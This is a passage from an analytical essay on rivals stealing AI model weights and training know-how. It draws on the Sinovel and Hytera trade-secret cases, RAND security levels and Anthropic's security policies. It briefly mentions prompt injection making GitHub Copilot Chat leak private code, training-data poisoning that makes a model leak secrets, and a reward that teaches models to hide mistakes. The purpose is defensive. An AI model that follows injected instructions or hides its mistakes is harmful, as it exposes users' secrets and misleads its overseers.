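Collecting the money has been slow. With interest, costs and legal fees, the original judgment came to $631.6 million. By July 2026 Hytera had paid $232 million of it, according to The Critical Communications Review's *Motorola Solutions Recovers $232 Million From Hytera* (2026), plus $61 million in royalties on later sales. Of the $157 million that Hytera paid in 2025, Motorola received $141 million after taxes, according to *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in Motorola's annual report.

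Hytera's resistance explains part of the delay. The appeals court found that the company had deleted stolen documents, fabricated evidence about its research costs and obstructed inquiries into its ability to pay. Hytera also secretly filed a competing lawsuit in Shenzhen, its home city. In response, the American trial court in April 2024 banned worldwide sales of Hytera's two-way radios and fined the company $1 million a day until it withdrew the suit (Motorola Solutions, 2025).

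That ban was a penalty for disobeying the court. In 2020 the trial judge had refused to permanently ban Hytera from using the stolen technology, partly because a worldwide order would be hard to manage during the pandemic. Instead, the judge made Hytera pay Motorola royalties on future sales. A court might likewise let a rival keep using an AI model built with stolen weights if it paid royalties.

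By then Hytera was redesigning its radios, and in 2021 it launched a new series that it claimed to have designed "from the ground up". Judge Martha Pacold of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois rejected that claim in her August 2025 *Memorandum Opinion and Order*. She found that the new radios were substantially the same and still benefited from Motorola's engineering, and ordered Hytera to pay $59.3 million in royalties and $11.2 million in interest. Hytera has appealed. The owner of a stolen model might use similar reasoning against a model trained on its answers, although the link would be harder to prove than with radio code.

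Hytera also pleaded guilty to a criminal conspiracy, under an agreement that allowed a fine of up to $60 million, the Department of Justice announced. In March 2026 a judge fined it $50 million and put it on probation for five years, according to the department's *Chinese Telecommunications Company Fined $50 Million for Conspiring To Steal Technology* (2026). The engineer Chen recruited has pleaded guilty and agreed to cooperate with prosecutors. Six other employees charged in the case have not been arrested.

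### Whether the thefts paid

The trial court in Chicago calculated that Hytera had made about $272 million from the stolen technology between 2010 and June 2019. Its payments to Motorola and the criminal fine total $343 million, so by these figures Hytera lost money on the theft, and it still owes much of the judgment. Jiemian's *Hytera ordered to pay $50 million in US trade secret case* adds that the compensation pushed Hytera into losses year after year.

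But Hytera had the profits long before it paid the penalties. At 8 percent a year, $272 million invested in 2015, roughly the middle of the period, would have grown to about $630 million by 2026. The theft also made Hytera one of the two main competitors in its market, a position worth more than the profits the court counted. Hytera may still have profited overall, particularly if it never pays the rest of the penalties.

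| | Sinovel | Hytera |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | 2011 | 2008 |
| First American charge or lawsuit | 2013 | 2017 |
| Owner's loss, as found in the criminal case | Over $550 million | $214 million |
| Paid to the owner | $57.5 million | $293 million by July 2026 |
| Criminal fine | $1.5 million | $50 million |

The two companies paid very different shares of the owner's loss, so a firm planning a theft could not easily predict its own penalty. Both had American subsidiaries and sold products in the United States, and both eventually paid, so neither case shows that foreign companies can ignore American courts. A court would have much less leverage over a firm with no business outside its home country.

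### What carries over to AI

AMSC's investigators could examine turbines in Massachusetts, and Motorola could examine radios that anyone could buy. But if a developer runs a model only on its own machines, a company that suspects the model uses its stolen weights can examine only the model's answers. If the developer also limits accounts to people with a local telephone number or identity card, the company may have trouble even sending its secret prompts. A protected home market can therefore weaken premise 2 as well as premise 3.

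Such a market may also include customers the original developer does not serve, as with Claude in China. The thief would not have to match the developer's costs or official prices there.

A foreign thief could also delay the case until the copy had lost its value. In May 2026 the appeals court that heard the Sinovel and Hytera cases ruled that a plaintiff may not serve a lawsuit by email on a company in mainland China, because an international treaty requires slower official channels (Morrison Foerster, *Seventh Circuit Joins Second Circuit*, 2026). The ruling came in a trademark case, but the treaty covers civil and commercial lawsuits generally. Sinovel's dispute over a summons lasted two years, while a copied model might beat freely available ones for only a few weeks. A court could still award damages afterwards, but it could not stop the thief from using the copy while it was valuable.

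State backing is harder to assess. American agencies judged that the Chinese government probably knew about distillation campaigns by six Chinese companies (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). Knowing about the campaigns is much less than ordering them or promising to protect the companies. But China has also threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain its AI models (Martindale, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, 2026). A government willing to retaliate over distillation might also help a company resist a judgment over stolen weights. The Chinese embassy in Washington has denied the distillation accusations, saying that Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property, according to TechRadar.

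A shortage of chips matters more in AI than it did for turbines or radios. If training a leading model takes 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, training takes about 14.5 million chip-days. A firm with 20,000 chips would need almost two years, by which time the model would be badly out of date. But the same firm could run 1,250 copies of a finished model at once, at 16 chips per copy.

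A company with enough chips to run a leading model but too few to train one would gain much less from a stolen recipe than from stolen weights. If the recipe halved the compute needed, a two-year training run would still take a year. Premise 4, that know-how is worth more than weights, is therefore weakest for such a company. US export controls on chips are meant to put Chinese companies in this position, so they may also make weights a more attractive target.

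The Cipher Brief warns that such a company could get more out of its chips by stealing an unreleased American model and distilling it into smaller ones that take less computing power to run. It could sell the small models and keep the stolen one for training. DeepSeek has already used distillation lawfully, to transfer reasoning skills from its own R1 model to smaller models.

### What still holds such firms back

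Most leading Chinese laboratories want foreign customers, so they are more like Hytera than a firm that sells only at home. Alibaba's New York listing gives American investors and regulators some power over it, and any laboratory that sells subscriptions abroad depends on foreign banks, app stores and cloud providers. A company can also face judgments in several countries. After winning a copyright and patent case against Hytera in Australia, Motorola Solutions announced that Australia was the third country to hold Hytera accountable.

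Governments can also act without waiting for a court. The State Department could sanction Zhisuan and its alleged backers without a judgment against them or proof that anyone had built anything from Google's documents. TechRadar reports that the department has also told American diplomats around the world to raise distillation with foreign governments. Proof of stolen weights would give those governments a much stronger reason to keep a company out of public contracts.

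Many Chinese laboratories also publish their models' weights, so the owner of a stolen model could run the most reliable tests on them. A laboratory that does this would seriously risk exposure if it published a lightly altered copy. It could keep one model closed, but competitors would ask why if that model were suddenly much better than its published ones. It could still use the copy privately to help train a model of its own, then publish that model.

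Chinese courts are another constraint on theft, at least between Chinese companies. In 2024 the Supreme People's Court ordered the electric car maker WM Motor to pay its rival Geely about 640 million yuan (nearly $90 million) over trade secrets taken by former Geely staff, more than AMSC received from Sinovel. A Chinese lab that stole another's weights could face a serious penalty at home. The case is weaker evidence of how a Chinese court would treat an American developer's claim against a company of national importance.

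The most important restraint may be that distillation is easier, so a laboratory that can improve its model this way has less reason to risk a break-in. The American agencies wrote that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the six companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that OpenAI told a US House committee that Chinese companies had progressed from copying a model's reasoning to longer processes that generate training data, clean it and teach a model which answers to prefer. Martindale notes that even if providers block direct requests, it is hard to stop distillers from buying conversations from third parties.

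Rivals will have more reason to steal weights if providers make distillation difficult or keep their best models in-house for longer. A company that had relied on querying Claude or GPT-6 Astra would then have to develop their abilities itself, fall behind, or consider stealing the weights.

### Five kinds of rival

The argument that rivals would target know-how rather than weights is weakest for a large American laboratory when a competitor's unreleased model speeds up research far more than the laboratory's own. The leading laboratories are probably too close together for this to be common now. If one pulled well ahead, the others would have more to gain from stealing its weights and more to fear from losing the race.

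A cloud company with its own models has the same motive and better access, since competitors' weights run on machines in its buildings. But it would risk a large business unrelated to its own models, so it would probably need a bigger advantage to be tempted.

A Chinese laboratory that sells abroad has to consider both foreign courts and the value of its chips. Selling a copy of the stolen weights openly would endanger its foreign business, so it would do better to use the copy privately. A firm that serves only a protected market could sell the copy openly, which makes it the clearest exception to the argument. If no court or government would act against such a firm, it also does not meet the definition of a legitimate competitor.

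Small resellers are an exception for a different reason. They don't train models, so a training recipe is useless to them, and they have few assets to lose in a lawsuit. Few could break into a frontier developer, but one might buy a leaked copy of the weights. In the grey market, it could pass the copy off as access to Claude, because the copy would give the answers customers expect from Claude. Anthropic could expose the reseller by sending a secret prompt through the service and finding that the prompt never reached Anthropic's own machines.

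For each rival, the table lists the premise most likely to fail: 1 (a copy earns little unless it is deployed), 2 (selling a copy openly exposes it), 3 (the penalties outweigh the gain) or 4 (know-how is worth more than a copy).

| Rival | Most profitable use of a copy | Premise that fails | What still holds it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large US laboratory | Research with an unreleased model | 1, if its own model is much weaker | Prosecution, witnesses, a near-equal model of its own |
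| Cloud company with its own models | Research with a model it hosts | 1, if its own model is much weaker | Loss of cloud customers, prosecution |
| Chinese laboratory selling abroad | Research and training data | 1; partly 3, because penalties come late; 4, if it lacks training chips | Foreign sales, sanctions, easier distillation |
| Firm serving only a protected market | Open sale at home | 3; 2, if outsiders cannot open accounts; 4, if it lacks training chips | Local competition, a copy that soon goes out of date |
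| Small reseller | Sale under another name | 3 and 4 | No means of stealing the weights itself, few chips |

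## What should a laboratory's threat model say about rivals?

A laboratory's threat model should treat rivals mainly as a threat to know-how, but that is no reason to protect the weights any less. The argument that rivals would target know-how instead of weights depends on their fear of lawsuits, lost customers and prison, and many other thieves have little to fear from these.

### Why weights still need strong protection

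An intelligence service can use a stolen model for hacking or surveillance without selling anything, and it doesn't have to worry about losing customers. A criminal group could demand a ransom for the file, sell it or use the model for fraud. Someone who believes models should be open could publish the weights, and the owner cannot get them back once they are public, as the LLaMA and NovelAI leaks showed.

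Such a theft could also harm people outside the company. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks, one trigger for stronger protection was a model's ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A thief with such a model's weights could remove its safeguards and use it unobserved.

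Rivals' preference for know-how also depends partly on how well a laboratory guards its weights. If an employee could copy the weights as easily as a document, a rival could use the stolen model privately at little extra risk. If a laboratory weakened its protections because competitors seemed uninterested in its weights, stealing them would become more attractive.

Weights are also easier to protect than most know-how. RAND interviewed 32 experts for its 2024 report, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. It concluded that most people who use a model do not need to read the whole weight file, so a laboratory can give them an interface that returns answers but resists copying. Many more people need to know the architecture, including those who improve the model or make it run efficiently. The main difficulty in protecting weights is that customers expect online access, so a laboratory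 cannot completely isolate a model it sells.

### RAND's two sets of levels

RAND's 2024 report set out five weight security levels, WSL1 to WSL5. In 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. Each level is meant to stop the attacker class with the same number, so WSL3 and ISL3 should stop OC3, which includes industrial espionage organisations and insiders.

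At WSL2 and above, a laboratory keeps its weights only on servers, never on laptops, so it can concentrate its defences on a few machines and monitor their outgoing connections. If those connections carry no more than ten megabytes a second, copying a two-terabyte model takes more than two days, while copying a one-megabyte training recipe takes a tenth of a second.

A laboratory cannot confine insights to servers in the same way, because researchers have to discuss and remember them. The RAND team therefore relies mainly on compartments, which are groups of secrets that only certain people may see. Vetting reduces the chance of admitting a spy, and departure procedures deal with people who already know the secrets.

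The RAND team illustrates the levels with Dr. Chen, the researcher who needed to know only how a training recipe depended on the data but received the whole recipe through a chat channel. There were no compartments in that example. The table shows what she would receive at each level.

| Level | Main additions for insights | What Dr. Chen gets |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Basic detection of intruders on computers and networks | The full recipe, from an internal repository open to all staff |
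| ISL2 | Sharing by need, security training, departure procedures | A summary from the recipe team's leader |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with codenames, an insider-threat programme | A summary without the techniques, sent through a monitored channel |
| ISL4 | Separate encryption for each compartment, approval by two people | A summary with a hidden marker that identifies her copy |
| ISL5 | Separate secure buildings, no remote work on insights | A summary carried by hand from people whose names she does not know |

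The levels are cumulative, and insight security builds on weight security, but a laboratory may choose different levels for the two. The RAND team gives the example of a company that aims for WSL4 but only ISL2 because it thinks attackers are more likely to want the weights. A laboratory that is seriously concerned about competitors has a reason to raise the insight level without lowering the weight level.

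ISL3 is the natural standard for a laboratory to aim for when defending against a commercial rival. Under ISL3, employees sign a separate confidentiality agreement for each compartment, and software watches for unusual behaviour and blocks attempts to send protected files outside. The company also bans personal devices from AI research, disables removable storage, screens new staff and carries out spot checks. Controls like these should catch copying such as Linwei Ding's much sooner than Google did.

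ISL3 could also help in court, because compartments are evidence that the company took reasonable steps to protect its secrets. Former staff sometimes do not realise that what they know is proprietary. An agreement that names the compartment and a reminder on their last day make it harder for them to claim ignorance.

### What the experts feared most

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues based their levels on published sources and the judgment of 20 experts. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and ten contributed separately. Before the workshop, participants rated which attacks were feasible and how well defences would work. The team then compared attackers' capabilities with the strength of the defences and adjusted the levels where the two did not match. It also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each.

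The result was a list of 44 attack vectors, meaning ways of getting at a secret. The team carried over 38 from the work on weights and added six that apply specifically to insights:

- learning secrets from former employees;
- drawing secrets out of staff in conversation;
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder;
- watching or listening from outside a building;
- hiding cameras or microphones inside it;
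- poisoning a model's training data so that it later leaks secrets.

The first five hardly matter for weights, because nobody can recite or photograph a trillion numbers. They matter more for know-how, because one photograph of a whiteboard may contain an entire idea.

Workshop participants consistently gave the highest priority to human intelligence, the espionage term for obtaining secrets through people. It includes bribery, blackmail, seduction and training a candidate to get a job at the target. Hytera did something similar when it paid an engineer who still worked at Motorola. Human intelligence also includes elicitation, in which someone steers an innocent-seeming conversation towards a secret. For example, a competitor's researcher at a conference might remark that nobody can get a certain method to work on large models, and an engineer who has done it may correct them before realising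 what the correction reveals.

The experts judged former employees a feasible source for every class of attacker, even an OC1 amateur. They gave the same rating to exposed passwords, misconfigured systems, attacks through outside software and tricks that persuade staff to help an intruder. These attacks require little skill because they rely mainly on defenders' mistakes. A rival has the further advantage of meeting a laboratory's former employees in ordinary job interviews.

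Need-to-know rules limit how much know-how departing employees take with them. Suppose 400 people can open a valuable recipe and 10 percent of them leave each year. The laboratory then loses 40 people a year who could have read it. If only 30 people have access, the number falls to three, and the laboratory can much more easily hold a careful exit interview with each of them.

A laboratory's own AI tools can bypass these rules. If a coding assistant can search every repository, it may give an employee suggestions based on code the employee is not allowed to see. Outsiders can exploit this access too. In 2025 researchers showed that hidden instructions could make GitHub's Copilot Chat assistant reveal code and passwords from private repositories. A laboratory that runs thousands of agents therefore needs to restrict what each agent can read, as it does for staff.

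The findings are expert opinion, so they depend on who took part. Three participants specialised in human-intelligence attacks, which may have helped put that threat at the top. Only one participant was listed as an AI researcher, so the group was better placed to judge how attacks work than how much the defences would slow research. The appendix that the RAND team cites for the full scores covers compartments instead, so readers cannot check how close the ratings were or how much the experts disagreed about a particular attack.

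### Anthropic's stated threat model

Anthropic's May 2025 policy was unusually direct in counting rivals as a threat. The attackers that its stronger security standard, ASL-3, had to stop from stealing weights included criminal groups, terrorists, "corporate espionage teams" and Anthropic's own employees. The standard did not have to stop state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic, nor about ten other groups with similar resources. Anthropic expected the standard to require 5 to 10 percent of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks.

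Anthropic also excluded sophisticated insiders, which it defined as those who have continuous access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The standard does cover basic insiders, who don't have continuous access and can't request temporary access. The previous version excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, so the new version excludes a larger group.

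The company's explanation was about catastrophes. It thought that people seeking help with weapons were more likely to get around a model's safeguards than to steal its weights, and that the few employees capable of theft made little difference to this risk. That may justify leaving those employees out of a policy on catastrophic risk, but it doesn't justify leaving them out of a commercial threat model, because one of them could give a competitor the whole model.

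The exclusion of sophisticated insiders matters to Oliver Habryka's criticism of November 2025. He argued that Anthropic had promised to withstand espionage teams at the companies that host Claude, and probably could not. Anthropic had also promised to document how its models would meet the standard in a partner's data centre. A team at Amazon or Google that stole the weights on an executive's orders would be a corporate espionage team. But some of its members might have continuous access to the machines. If a cloud provider's staff can count as insiders, those members would be sophisticated insiders, and the exclusion would cover them.

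The policy is ambiguous about whether cloud providers' staff count as insiders. Its list of attackers refers to "internal employees", which suggests Anthropic's own staff, but its definition of a sophisticated insider depends on access and does not mention an employer. If cloud staff count as insiders, the commitment does not cover the competitors with the best access to Claude. If they do not, Anthropic has promised to protect against people who may control the machines that run Claude. A laboratory can avoid this ambiguity by listing its cloud providers separately and stating whether its defences should stop a lone technician, a team with executive backing, or both.

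Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) kept the main distinction, describing the company's defences as covering corporate espionage but not sophisticated insiders. It said that stopping such insiders would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved", but did not settle whether cloud staff count as insiders. It listed ten notable controls, including limits on outgoing data, approval by a second employee for access to the weights, and hourly renewal of privileged logins.

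That description may already be out of date. Anthropic published another Risk Report on 14 August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), concern about AI hacking led Anthropic to change its appendix on weight security and its defences against distillation. The August report also disclosed an internal model that Anthropic does not plan to release, which is the kind of model whose weights a competitor would most want.

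Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, goes further in its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends security roughly in line with RAND's level 4 once AI can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. It also recommends that even malicious insiders with the highest access, up to the chief executive, gain little ability to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not commit to meeting these recommendations on its own.

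The same passage makes an exception for rivals bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime, who would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights. The exception makes sense if the aim is to prevent catastrophes, since a regulated competitor would presumably keep a stolen model under similar safeguards. But the competitor could still use the model to speed up its own research. A laboratory that wants to protect its business should not copy the exception unless the regime also punishes theft.

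None of these commitments clearly covers know-how. The ASL-3 standard is about stealing weights, so Anthropic could meet it in full even if a competitor hired away the people who knew its best recipe. Some of the February controls, such as hardware keys for logging in and a ban on unapproved software, would also protect documents. Anthropic also plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by insiders, which might reveal someone collecting recipes. A company has no particular reason to cover commercial secrets in a policy about catastrophic risk, though, and may prefer not to publish how it protects them.

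### Three attackers and one budget

A threat model is more useful if it links each attacker to a target, a route and a defence. The table does this for a US competitor, a state-backed firm with too few chips to train a leading model, and a criminal group.

| Attacker | Likeliest target | Likeliest route | Most useful defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US competitor | Recipes, failed experiments and plans | Hiring, job interviews and departing staff | Need-to-know access and departure procedures |
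| State-backed firm | Weights, especially of an unreleased model | State hackers or a recruited insider | Confining weights to servers, approval by two people, vetting |
| Criminal group | Anything it can sell or hold to ransom, including weights | Stolen passwords and unpatched software | Hardware keys, prompt updates and limits on outgoing data |

As an invented example, suppose the laboratory expects to lose $60 million a year to the competitor, $150 million to the state-backed firm and $50 million to criminals. For $10 million a year, it can introduce need-to-know access and better departure procedures, which reduce losses to the competitor by 40 percent and to the state-backed firm by 5 percent. For $30 million, it can strengthen the protection of its weights, which reduces losses to the state-backed firm by 30 percent and to criminals by 60 percent.

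The first measure saves $31.5 million and the second saves $75 million, so both are worth buying. If the laboratory considered only the competitor, it would buy the first and reject the second, because spending $30 million to protect weights would prevent no loss from a competitor that never steals them. The laboratory would forgo a net gain of $45 million, before counting any harm to the public.

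The same defence can also serve different purposes against a rival and a state. A company can give each recipient of a document a slightly different copy, perhaps with a harmless change to one setting. If a copy turns up in a competitor's files, the change shows who leaked it. The change is something like a model's fingerprint and makes the theft of know-how easier to prove, although usually only after a court has ordered the competitor to open its files. The owner might never get that order against a state, so the marked copies would mainly help it find the insider.

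### What compartments would cost

The RAND team expects ISL3 to cause noticeable friction but to stay within what defence contractors and other regulated companies already do. ISL4 would intrude much further into employees' lives. They would face strict rules on foreign travel and would have to report certain relationships and submit publications and social media posts for review. They could work remotely only from approved fixed locations, and guards might search them as they left secure areas. Mandatory holidays would give colleagues covering for an absent employee a chance to notice anything odd.

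At ISL5, researchers could work on protected insights only in secure buildings and might have to live on site or nearby. Those in the most sensitive compartments could not work in any other compartment. That restriction would be a serious problem for AI research, where one person may need to understand the data, the architecture and the training method together. The RAND team thinks some measures might require government help. It advises any laboratory that may need them to start early, since secure buildings and vetting programmes can take years to set up.

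The experts generally agreed that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether the secrets were valuable enough to justify the disruption such measures would cause. They were also split over physical defences such as soundproof rooms. Experts from the intelligence world mostly considered these essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money.

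Dividing research into compartments could easily cost a laboratory more in lost productivity than the secrets are worth. If a laboratory spends $5 billion a year on research and compartments make all of it 5 percent less productive, it loses $250 million a year. In the earlier example, stealing a good training method and using it for six months was worth about $115 million to a rival. If the owner loses about the same amount, the compartments would have to prevent more than two such thefts a year to be worthwhile.

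A laboratory can reduce this cost by protecting only selected insights. If compartments cover projects that use 5 percent of the research budget, and slow those projects by the same 5 percent, they cost $12.5 million a year. Preventing one $115 million theft every nine years would then cover the cost. The RAND team does not say which particular insights to protect, but it suggests tighter limits around techniques that transfer easily to other systems or are likely to stay valuable for a long time. A method that customers can infer from the product needs less secrecy after launch.

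A laboratory can't easily choose in advance which projects need ISL3, since a small experiment may produce the year's most valuable idea, and dozens of colleagues may have read about it before anyone notices its value. It could start all research at ISL2 and move a project to ISL3 when early results look promising, though some people outside the compartment will already know part of the secret.

Compartments can also hide safety problems from the people most likely to notice them. Anthropic used to share its unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who held its regular internal clearance. Since July 2026 it has promised them to at least 200 employees, while the rest of that group receives a version with minimal redactions. It said that some information is important to its assessment of risk but too sensitive to share so widely, especially as the company grows. The company relies on employees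 to object if the public version leaves out something important, and fewer of them can now compare it with the full text.

A laboratory can often share a safety finding without the recipe behind it. For example, a team could warn all its colleagues, and even competitors, that a certain kind of reward teaches models to hide their mistakes, while keeping the exact training settings secret. Researchers who wanted to reproduce the problem might still need those settings. The laboratory could give them access to only that information, much as Anthropic shows nearly unredacted reports to outside reviewers bound by confidentiality.
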